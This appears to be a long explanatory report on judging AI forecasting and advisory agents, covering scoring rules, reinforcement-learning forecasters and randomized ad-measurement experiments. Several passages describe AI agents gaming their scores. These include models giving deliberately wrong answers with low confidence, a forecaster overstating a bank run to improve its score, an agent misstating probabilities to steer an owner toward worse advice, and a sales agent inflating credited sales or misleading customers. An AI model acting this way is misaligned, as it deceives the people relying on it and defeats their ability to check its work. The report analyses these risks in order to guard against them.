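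### The Brier score

A forecaster who says something will "probably" happen can hardly be wrong, so researchers ask for a probability p. They set y to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A single score reveals little, because if a higher tariff has a 70% chance given everything the agent knows, there is still a 30% chance it won't happen. Average scores are more informative.

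| Stated probability | Score if the tariff rises | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest answer has the best expected score. If q is the agent's true probability, then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent can't change q(1 − q), the uncertainty of the event itself, and (p − q)² is zero only when the agent states the probability it believes. A formula with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Another is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

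### Foresight Learning

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used such scores as rewards for language models. Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, calls its method Foresight Learning. In the 2026 version it works as follows:

1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a past date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later.
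2. The model sees only information from before that date, which the researchers call masking. It reasons about the question and states a probability, four separate times.
3. A different model reads later news and decides what happened, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers discard cases that it can't settle with high confidence.
4. Each forecast earns its log score, and training makes the better ones among the four more probable.

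The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. Some of the test questions came from the same software, and people wrote the others for the forecasting website Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events happen. For example, if events it rates 80% likely happen 60% of the time, the gap at that level is 20 percentage points.

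| Test and measure | Qwen3-32B before training | After training | Qwen3-235B, untrained for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Metaculus, calibration error | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
| Generated questions, Brier score | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| Generated questions, calibration error | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

On Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The smaller model also overtook a model seven times its size. But its Brier score started at 0.247, barely better than answering 50% to every question. The questions also covered events only days or weeks away.

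The 2025 paper tested its trained model, which has 14 billion parameters, on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. The model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

A newer system, AlphaBet, also learns to search for its own evidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the system forecast the same events on several dates and rewarded each forecast after the event. On events from March to May 2026, its Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Because many questions had several possible answers, this score sums the squared errors across the answers and can reach 2. Spreading the probability evenly across the answers scored 0.771. The crowd's forecasts on the same dates were still better than AlphaBet's, and gave the actual outcome a geometric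 average of about 1.5 times as much probability.

### When training undoes the scoring rule

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if training doesn't distort the scores. Many developers use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division, called normalization, steadies training but can teach the model to exaggerate.

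Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and half of a large group of forecasts say 60% while the other half say 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from the event's failure more than twice as much as the lesson from its success. Ye and colleagues show that training then pushes forecasts toward a false target,

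target(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] / [the sum of q/σ over all outcomes],

where q(k) is the true chance of outcome k and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores when k occurs. (The exact formula adds a small constant to each σ.) Here 0.7/0.06 is 11.7 and 0.3/0.14 is 2.1, so the target is 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 80% and 90%, the target is 93%. If forecasts lie close together around p, the odds of the target equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of p. Forecasts of anything more likely than not therefore keep climbing toward certainty.

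Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in a simulation, where the forecasts ended at the highest or lowest probability available. They also trained a model to predict the results of real gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with normalization and 0.04 without, but its forecasts were on the right side of 50% about equally often, so a buyer who only counted correct calls would not have noticed the difference. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% under standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the normalization.

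When there are several possible outcomes, the false target can also flatten a forecast or favour the wrong outcome. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet's underlying model on the log score. Training with normalization worsened the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it improved the score to 0.687. When they trained on the Brier score instead, the model scored 0.763 with normalization and 0.673 without, but about half of that gap came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score.

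The simple remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division, as the 2026 version of Foresight Learning does. Capping the log score's penalty, which developers often do to keep it finite, can also damage the incentive. Ye and colleagues point out that if the cap treats every probability below 0.1% alike, a model scores best by calling such events impossible. That would matter to an owner asking about a rare disaster that could ruin her.

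### Answers that leak into the test

Developers rarely want to wait for events, so they mostly test forecasters on the past. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) illustrates the danger of this with a 2021 statement by the US central bank. A model asked whether the statement implies rising inflation may simply remember that inflation rose.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the question appears in a 2025 test of settled questions, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another could be answered without real forecasting for similar reasons. Search engines can leak later information too.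 A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021.

Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort the score. Suppose an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that a leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error, so moving it halfway removes three quarters.

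The usual test for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions settled after that date, and four of the models still appeared to have seen the answers. Models know more about the weeks just after their data end than about later months, so their scores decline even without a leak. Better tests look for a sudden jump at the cutoff date or compare the model with another whose data end earlier. These tests found no significant leakage at the dates examined in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual comparison. Past questions can therefore be useful, but a buyer can avoid the problem by recording forecasts before the events happen.

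### Easy questions and bold bets

A vendor that chooses its own questions can get an excellent score without any skill. If it asks only about events that happen 2% of the time and always forecasts 2%, it is perfectly calibrated and its average Brier score is about 0.02, a ninth of what the trained Qwen model scored on Metaculus. The buyer can remove most of this advantage by comparing the vendor with a market or another forecaster on the same questions.

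A model can also make questions easier for itself. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question and state how confident they are. If a model with a 60% chance of being right answers honestly, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states almost no confidence in it, the penalty is close to zero. In experiments on practical datasets, models did this selectively. Adding one point for a correct answer removes the incentive, because an honest answer then scores 0.36 on average and a deliberately wrong one scores about zero. An agent scored on forecasts about its own proposals would have a similar incentive to propose hopeless plans and correctly predict their failure.

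Contests can reward bold guesses. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win, and lower scores are better. An honest forecaster says 50% to all ten and scores 0.25. Two gamblers each bet on a different party and answer every question with 90% or 10% accordingly, so one scores 0.01 and the other 0.81. Their average is 0.41, yet a buyer who hires whoever comes first will always hire a gambler. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to maximizing the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They say it is unclear whether language models use such strategies. Even if they don't, a vendor that keeps the top scorer among many versions would favour lucky gambles. Testing over several periods, each with different major events, makes a lucky gambler less likely to come first.

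### Good results from bad reasons

The Brier score measures how close a forecast's probability is to the outcome, regardless of the reasoning behind it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without learning to reason properly.

Suppose an event with a 30% chance happens. A forecast of 80% based on an invented rumour scores 0.04, while a sound forecast of 30% scores 0.49 (lower is better). Foresight Learning applies the reward to all the text that led to a forecast, so it strengthens the habit of inventing rumours in this case. Across many similar events the error corrects itself, because such rumours turn out wrong more often than right. For rare events, such as a change in a country's currency, there may never be enough cases to correct it.

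Explanations written after the result are even less reliable, since a fluent agent can write a plausible explanation for any result. A buyer should at least record the agent's reasons before the event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that even coherent reasoning written beforehand may not be what produced the forecast.

### Forecasts that change the event

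Suppose the agent predicts that the shop will sell 100 pairs of a new shoe, so the owner orders 100. If 150 people want the shoe, the shop still sells exactly 100, and the forecast looks perfect.

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show what can happen when it does. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run then becomes

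p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each produces exactly the chance it states. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the AI has a reason to avoid 60%. It gets its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so it is still an overstatement.

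The example is hypothetical. In Foresight Learning, the events were over before the model made its forecasts, so training could not reward it for influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model trained on past events might still try to influence future ones once it knows that people act on its forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scoring rules that discourage such manipulation in a theoretical model that includes audits. A firm could instead keep forecasts sealed until the event, but then it couldn't use them. It could also ask for a separate forecast for each way it might respond, but the forecasts would then serve as advice about which response to choose.

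### Advice when the firm tries only one option

Suppose the owner will open one store, either in the city centre, where it has a 60% chance of making money, or in a village, where it has a 10% chance. She asks the agent for both probabilities, chooses the location with the higher one and scores the agent's forecast for the store she opens. If the agent answers honestly, she chooses the city and its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. If it says 5% for the city and 10% for the village, she chooses the village and its expected score is 0.09. The agent therefore improves its expected score by giving her worse advice, and nobody can test the false 5% because the city store never opens.

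*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes this problem and looks for a substitute outcome to score. Chen, Kash and Ruberry explain that rewarding honest forecasts for a decision requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The owner could follow the agent's forecasts 95% of the time, choose the other option 5% of the time, and weight scores from the rare choice twenty times as heavily. That might be acceptable for the design of a web page, but few people would be willing to open a store in the location with the worse forecast so that the agent has a reason to forecast honestly.

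Chen and colleagues also show that the owner can ask only for a recommendation and design the payment so that the agent earns the most by recommending her best option. In the example, a share of the profit might work. This gives the agent a reason to recommend the best option it knows of, but doesn't show whether the agent knows anything useful.

Some advice is easier to score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes judging a recommendation against an outside event, whether or not anyone follows the recommendation. If the agent recommends buying leather now instead of in June, the June price will show whether that was right. An investment fund can likewise see how the start-ups it rejected turned out, although its money might have changed how they did. The method fails when the advice determines what anyone can observe, as with the two stores.

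This problem is most severe for long-range strategies. Suppose the owner follows the agent's advice to build her own brand instead of opening more stores. Five years later, annual profit has risen by $300,000.

| What would usually have happened | Own brand | More stores | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +$300,000 | +$100,000 | Good |
| Case 2 | +$300,000 | +$600,000 | Bad |
| Case 3 | A loss, nine times in ten | +$100,000 | Bad, but lucky |

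The shop's accounts are identical in all three cases. A vendor could put the $300,000 in its advertising without saying anything false.

### How many decisions reveal a good adviser

Even on the generous assumption that a panel could always tell which of two options had been better, it would need patience to distinguish an adviser from a coin-flipper. The table gives the approximate number of independent decisions required, using a test that a coin-flipper passes 5% of the time and the adviser passes 80% of the time.

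| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 80% | 15 |

A firm that makes four major decisions a year would need almost forty years to recognise an adviser who is right 60% of the time. After 20 decisions, a coin-flipper has a 25% chance of being right at least 12 times, and the adviser has a 24% chance of being right at most ten times. The firm could recognise an outstanding adviser much sooner, but even a modest advantage can be worth a lot of money.

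Unlike a human consultant, an AI agent can advise a thousand firms at once and collect 150 decisions in a week. But these decisions might not be independent. If the agent tells every firm to borrow and expand and the economy then booms, the thousand successes are closer to one lucky bet. Strategies also take years to produce results. And no panel can really see how the rejected options would have turned out, so the vendor would need to compare the advised firms with similar firms that did not follow the advice.

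### Whether forecasting skill carries over to strategy

Since strategy is hard to score, a firm might train an agent on settled questions and hope that its judgement improves everywhere. Lee and colleagues are optimistic about this and suggest that better probabilistic reasoning could help general AI agents and AI scientists. There is some evidence that the skill transfers. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on generated questions also improved on human-written ones. AlphaBet learned to find better evidence as well as to state better probabilities, and other models forecast slightly more accurately when they read the articles it had found. Training it on several dates per event helped most with events more than two weeks away.

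But these are transfers from one set of settled questions to another. Half of AlphaBet's test forecasts came within six days of the event's closing date, a much shorter horizon than that of a ten-year plan. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that success on forecasting benchmarks leads to general forecasting ability, partly because the questions overrepresent topics such as American politics, sport and cryptocurrency. Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions either. Xu and colleagues cite M6, a financial forecasting competition that highlighted the difference between predicting well and investing profitably. A strategist must also think of options and anticipate how rivals will respond, whereas a forecaster usually answers a question that someone else has written.

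It seems reasonable to expect forecasting skill to carry over somewhat to strategy, mainly to the parts that are themselves forecasts. A good record on settled questions is therefore only a weak reason to trust an agent's strategic advice, though a poor record is a good reason to distrust it. The owner can make such a record more useful by splitting the plan for her own brand into questions with dates, such as whether a factory will deliver acceptable samples by March or whether at least 2,000 people will order the shoe in its first season. She would then learn early if the agent had misjudged the market, but not whether more stores would have been better. If she also rewarded the agent for forecasting these answers correctly, it would have a reason to prefer plans with predictable milestones, even when a less predictable plan was worth more.

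## Checking metrics with randomized experiments

The shop can test small decisions that it makes thousands of times a day, such as whether to show someone an ad or a chat window, by choosing at random and comparing the average results. It can't do this when choosing between two places for a store, because it can open only one.

### Holdouts and ghost ads

A holdout is a randomly chosen group from which a firm withholds an ad, a feature or an agent. Suppose the shop has 140,000 visitors a month and hides its chat agent from a random half of them. The half with the agent spends $500,000 and the other half spends $475,000. Apart from chance, the agent caused the $25,000 difference, so it would add about $50,000 in sales a month if every visitor could use it, compared with the $200,000 credited to it on the dashboard.

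Random assignment should put about the same number of people who had already decided to buy in each group, even though no record shows who they are. Nobody therefore had to decide whether the agent caused any particular order.

Software can do this for every campaign automatically. Konitzer describes a system that combines each customer's identifier with a key specific to the campaign and converts the result into a number from 0 to 99. With a 10% holdout, customers who get a number below 10 don't receive the campaign. Each customer keeps the same number throughout a campaign but gets an unrelated number for the next, so a firm can run many such experiments at once.

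Ads are harder to test because most people who could see an ad never do. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) explain in *Ghost Ads* that sometimes 3% or less of the people in an experiment see the ad. At 3%, an ad that adds $1 of sales per person who sees it adds only three cents per person across the whole group, and the other 97% contribute only noise. If sales vary as much among people who see the ad as among those who don't, an experiment that could leave the 97% out of its analysis would need only about a thirty-third as many participants.

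The advertiser knows who saw the ad, but not who in the holdout would have seen it. Advertisers used to solve this by showing the holdout a charity's ad and comparing the people who saw it with the people who saw the advertiser's ad. That stopped working once software began choosing an audience for each ad. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a luxury shoemaker advertises to one group and a sea turtle charity to the other. The software learns to show the shoe ad to people who read about fashion and the charity's ad to people who read about nature, so the two audiences differ.

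Ghost ads use the same swap as the Facebook experiments. When the shoe ad would have won the auction for someone in the holdout, the platform records this and shows whichever ad wins without it. The advertiser can then compare people who saw its ad with people in the holdout who would have seen it. When websites can refuse an ad after the auction, the platform instead runs a simulated auction for both groups and compares the people in each group for whom the shoe ad won, whether or not they saw it. Johnson and colleagues tested this version on a sports retailer's retargeting ads, which were shown to people who had looked at its products, and found that the ads raised sales by 10.8%.

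The shop could do the same with its agent by recording each moment when the agent would have started a chat with a visitor in the holdout. Only the first such moment for each visitor is comparable across the two groups, because the agent's later behaviour depends on the visitor's replies, and visitors in the holdout had nothing to reply to.

### Regional holdouts

A firm may be unable to recognise the same person on a phone and a laptop, or to see purchases on someone else's marketplace. It can then turn off ads in randomly chosen regions and compare total sales there with sales elsewhere, as eBay did with its search ads. This counts every sale the firm can assign to a region, including shop and telephone sales.

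But there are far fewer regions than people, so regional experiments can miss small effects. If each region's monthly sales vary by 10% for unrelated reasons, an experiment with 210 regions, half of them without ads, has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4%. With 20 regions, the change would have to be about 12.5%, which is more than most advertising achieves.

### The price of precision

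Even experiments on individuals need a surprisingly large number of people. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) describes a typical campaign using median figures from 19 experiments with large American retailers. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and sales average $7 per person while it runs. The standard deviation of sales is $75 per person, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%, to earn a healthy 25% return.

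To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation. Here that is 16 × (75/0.35)², or about 735,000 people in each group. If the effect were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many.

A sample of that size would only be enough to show that the ads had some effect. The campaign breaks even when it adds 28 cents per person, so a 25% return differs from no profit by only seven cents per person. Detecting that difference requires more than 18 million people in each group. The published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), covers 25 experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

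If the shop's sales are similarly volatile, its agent's true effect is also about 35 cents per visitor. With 140,000 new visitors a month, half of them without the agent, the shop would need ten and a half months to show that the agent has any effect at all. But it could test the vendor's figure much sooner. The gap between $200,000 and $50,000 is more than a dollar per visitor, and an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it would take about five weeks. A buyer can therefore refute a greatly inflated bill long before it can measure a modest benefit. (Lewis and Rao caution that small firms' sales may behave differently from those of the large retailers they studied.)

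The number of people an experiment needs doesn't grow with the size of the business, so a website with 147 million visitors could learn as much as the shop by experimenting on 1% of them. The comparison also doesn't depend on a reviewer being clever enough to catch the agent's mistakes. Experiments are therefore an unusually good way to check an agent at scale, though they work much better for large firms than for small ones.

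### Predicting the results of experiments that nobody ran

A platform could help smaller advertisers by learning from experiments on other campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, propose the following method:

1. The platform runs experiments on some campaigns and calculates how many conversions each one caused per dollar of spending.
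2. For each of these campaigns, it collects facts that would be available without a holdout. Some are choices made beforehand, such as the budget and audience. Others are results, such as the share of people who saw the ad and the number of last-click conversions.
3. A model learns to predict the conversions caused per dollar from these facts.
4. The platform applies the model to campaigns without a holdout.

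Attribution fails as a measure because it assumes that the ad caused every sale credited to it. Here, a model uses the credited sales only to help predict how many the ad caused. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, roughly half of last-click conversions in travel would have happened without the ad, compared with about a quarter in e-commerce. A model that learned only these rates would predict that the ad caused about 500 of every 1,000 credited conversions for a travel company and about 750 for an online shop.

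They tested the method on 998 American experiments at Meta. Many measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, and the paper counts each outcome as a separate experiment, for a total of 2,226. The table reports R², the share of the variation in the experiments' results that a prediction accounts for. Predicting the average result for every campaign would score zero.

| Prediction | R² |
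|---|---|
| Last-click conversions within seven days, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model using only choices made before the campaign | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the conversion rate among people eligible for the ad | 0.46 |
| The same, plus seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Full model, trained on only 50 experiments | 0.37 |
| Full model, applied to advertisers it had not seen | 0.72 |

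The score of 0.88 is probably too optimistic for a new advertiser. Advertisers often ran several experiments, so the model could be trained on one and tested on another. Outcomes from a single experiment could also appear in both the training and test data. The model scored 0.72 when tested on new advertisers, which avoids this overlap. Its score on small advertisers was 0.86 when it had been trained on small ones, but 0.30 when it had been trained only on medium and large ones. However, the data included only 55 results from small advertisers.

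Predictions also became less accurate over time. When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict those from 2020, R² was 0.60, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the same number of results from 2020. All the data come from the four months between November 2019 and March 2020, so a few weeks made a large difference. The earlier period included the Christmas shopping season, which may explain part of the drop, but any firm that uses such a model will have to predict across seasons.

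For many decisions, the model improves on attribution by less than one would expect from the R². Suppose an advertiser repeats a campaign only if it caused enough conversions per dollar. Across a range of thresholds, decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiment for 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click attribution. An advertiser using last-click attribution would rarely have rejected a good campaign but would often have approved a bad one, while the model's errors were more evenly split between the two.

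The researchers have ties to companies that benefit from such methods. Moakler works at Meta, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer hold positions at Amazon and used to work part-time for Facebook. Amazon's advertising business uses a version of the method, and Meta independently developed a similar one. The researchers warn that last-click conversions may be a much poorer guide in search advertising, where people often click because they already intend to buy.

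### TikTok's correction

TikTok applies the same idea to its own advertising to attract new users. Li and colleagues train a model on the days and channels where experiments have measured how many new users the ads added. The model predicts this gain for other days from the calendar, the state of the channel and signs of how many people would have joined without ads. They choose signs that a change in budget or attribution rules won't directly affect. If a channel gets credit for 1,000 new users and the model predicts a gain of 300, the system subtracts the other 700.

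Software then divides the 700 among campaigns, devices and ad placements, because managers set budgets at that level. Li and colleagues caution that these shares do not separately measure what each campaign caused. A manager could therefore improve a campaign's corrected figure without persuading anyone new to join, by making the campaign look like one that takes fewer users from other channels.

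The model was tested on experiments that took place after its training data ended, which is how a firm would have to use it. Over 18 rounds in up to eight markets, the correction reduced attribution error by 91%. A machine-learning model that did not use the experiments in this way reduced the error by 69%, but its results swung between large overestimates and large underestimates.

These forecasts are better evidence for the system than the 15-point fall in TikTok's cannibalization rate, which comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. TikTok could have given the corrected figures to teams in randomly chosen markets first and used the remaining markets as a control group.

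### Results that arrive late

An experiment can also take too long: the shop has to wait a year to learn whether its agent raises customers' yearly spending. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining several early results into a prediction of the late one. The shop would use past customers' records to learn how first-month behaviour predicts a year's spending. It would then run a one-month experiment, predict each person's yearly spending and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

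Suppose past customers who bought something in their first month spent an average of $120 over the year, and the others spent $40. If the agent raises the share who buy in the first month from 10% to 12%, the predicted gain is 2% of the $80 difference, or $1.60 per person.

The main assumption is that the agent affects yearly spending only through the early behaviour that the shop measures. If the agent wins first-month orders by annoying people, some of them will never return, and the $1.60 doesn't include that loss. The link between early and later spending must also be causal, and it must still hold. Past customers who bought early may have spent more because they were keen runners, and persuading a casual visitor to buy early won't make her a keen runner. If the agent only hurries people into orders they would have placed in March, the true gain is zero.

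The method sometimes works well. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training experiment in California, where employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

Netflix tested a simple version over a shorter delay. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the result after 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, though agreement was easier because most changes had no clear effect. Of the changes that the prediction would have approved, 79% also passed after 63 days, and none turned out to be clearly harmful. The prediction would have missed 35% of the changes that passed after 63 days.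 Zhang and colleagues argue that these misses are worth accepting because a company can test many more ideas when each test takes two weeks instead of nine.

Elaborate predictions of long-term outcomes may add little. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts broadly agreed that a measure's early value, such as first-week activity, is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value, such as activity after six months.

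Even a prediction learned from experiments can mislead. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, both early and late activity will be higher there, which can make one appear to cause the other. Sigerson and colleagues note that such links appear even when researchers shuffle the groups so that there is no real effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in two and compare the early result in one half with the late result in the other.

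### Whether a prediction survives optimization

Predictions like these can go wrong once someone tries to raise the predicted value. A participant in the workshop described a case in which past experiments show that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that wants a good score could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity as it did before.

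The same could happen to the shop. Suppose an experiment shows that the agent caused a quarter of its credited sales, so the shop agrees to pay a 20% commission on a quarter of the credited total. At first the bill is accurate. The agent is credited with $200,000 of sales and caused $50,000 of them, so the shop pays $10,000. But the vendor can still increase the bill by raising credited sales, even if the agent causes no more sales. If the agent learns to wait for full baskets, credited sales might rise to $320,000 while caused sales fall to $30,000. The shop would then pay $16,000 for $30,000 of extra sales.

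A model with more inputs would be harder to game but might still have this weakness. Adding last-click conversions raised the R² of the Meta model from 0.46 to 0.85, so a bidder rewarded for the model's predictions would have a strong incentive to seek cheap last-click conversions. Gordon and colleagues assume that the relationship between the inputs and the true effect stays the same. Their tests don't show what happens when a bidder is trained to maximize the prediction, so the R² of 0.88 doesn't show that the model would be reliable as a reward.

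The remedy is to keep running experiments. If the shop's next one showed that only $30,000 of the $320,000 was caused, the new rate would cut the monthly bill to $6,000. The vendor would have earned an extra $6,000 a month until the correction, and would then earn $4,000 a month less than before it gamed the metric. Whether gaming is profitable therefore depends on how soon the correction comes.

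A single shop might be slow to detect the gaming. The old rate predicts $80,000 of caused sales instead of $30,000, and reliably detecting that $50,000 gap takes ten and a half months even with half the visitors in the holdout. If 100 similar shops used the same agent and each withheld it from 5% of visitors, their combined data would reveal the gap in about a month. Each shop would lose about 5% of the sales the agent causes, which was $2,500 a month before the gaming began. The combined result would be an average, though, so an agent that behaved differently in one shop could still be overpaid there.

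The vendor also shouldn't be able to predict when the experiments will run. If they always ran in the first week of a quarter, the vendor could have the agent greet everyone that week and go back to waiting for full baskets afterwards. Choosing the weeks at random would prevent this, as would a small permanent holdout. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms continuously run background experiments that advertisers can't see, mainly to keep the training data representative.

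The agent also sees no sign that a holdout is running, because it never interacts with the people in the holdout and deals with other visitors as usual.

That protection disappears if the agent can find out who is in the holdout and influence those people in some other way. Suppose it also sends the shop's discount codes by email. It could raise its measured effect by sending fewer codes to people who can't use the chat, so that they buy less. The shop should therefore keep the holdout list from the agent and measure the combined effect of everything the agent does.

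Vendors can also optimize for the results of experiments. If a vendor tests 20 worthless versions of an agent, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A buyer can guard against this by testing the chosen version again on new people.

### What experiments miss

A holdout measures the agent's effect correctly only if the people with the agent don't affect the people without it. Suppose the shop has 100 pairs of a popular shoe and would sell all of them without the agent, 50 to each half of its visitors. The agent persuades people to buy sooner, so the half with the agent buys 80 pairs and the other half can buy only 20. The experiment shows a gain of 60 pairs, but total sales haven't changed. Comparing regions would solve this if each region had its own stock, but it wouldn't help with effects that spread to every region, such as publishers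 writing angrier posts to suit a feed's ranking.

Some harm takes longer to appear than most experiments last. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately showed some users worse results, they at first put more effort into rephrasing their searches, which could look like higher engagement. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users gradually lost confidence and came back less often. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Facebook found the opposite of Bing's pattern when it sent people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

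Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and seemed more common in published examples because a reversal makes a better story. They expected reversals mainly after changes to content quality or pricing, or after aggressive efforts to make money from games. But companies usually stop an experiment early if it looks bad, and they seldom run ordinary ones for long, so there is little systematic evidence either way. Running a few experiments for a year would provide more, which would be especially useful for agents whose vendors have a reason to push sales or engagement.

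An experiment also can't measure an outcome that nobody records. If the agent tells customers that a shoe is waterproof when it isn't, a holdout would correctly count the extra orders this causes, and the agent would earn its commission. The shop could discover the problem by comparing returns as well as orders. It would be less likely to find out about a customer who bought shoes that were wrong for her feet, blamed her own running for the pain and never complained. Surveying random customers from both groups might reveal that those who used the agent had more pain, but only if the survey included a question about pain.

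## Independent measurement and random audits

A randomized experiment allows a fair comparison, but someone still has to record who bought what. In online advertising, the company that sells the ads often keeps these records and reports the results. Advertisers have to trust the seller's count, much as the broadband company trusts its vendor's count of resolved cases.

### When the seller keeps the score

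In September 2016, Facebook disclosed that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. Fortune (2016) reported that for two years the company had excluded views shorter than three seconds from the average. Facebook told an advertising unit of Publicis that this had probably inflated the figure by 60% to 80%.

Suppose 100 people start a video ad. If 40 leave after one second and 60 watch for 20 seconds, the true average is 12.4 seconds, but leaving out the short views gives 20. The error can also change which ad looks better. If 100 people start another ad, and 80 leave after one second while 20 watch for 30 seconds, the true average is 6.8 seconds but the reported average is 30. An advertiser who relied on the reported averages would choose the other ad, even though most people left it after one second.

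Advertisers sued, alleging that the inflation was really 150% to 900%. Facebook agreed to pay $40 million in 2019 but still called the suit "without merit" (Fortune, 2019), so the settlement doesn't show whose estimate was right.

A later error affected Facebook's free conversion lift tool, which runs experiments comparing purchases by people who could see an advertiser's ads with purchases by a holdout group who could not. AdExchanger's *Facebook Conversion Lift Measurement Issue Goes Undetected For 12 Months* (2020) reports that a code error made the tool miss some purchases by people who had seen the ads. The error affected several thousand advertisers between August 2019 and August 2020.

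Even a small error of this kind matters, because the effect of an ad is usually a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the holdout makes 1,000 purchases and a group of the same size that can be shown the ads makes 1,100, including 300 by people who saw one. If the tool misses a tenth of those 300, the measured effect falls from 100 purchases to 70. The 663 Facebook experiments in *Close Enough?* began during the same year. It isn't clear whether the error affected the researchers' data, but if it did, their experiments understated the ads' effect.

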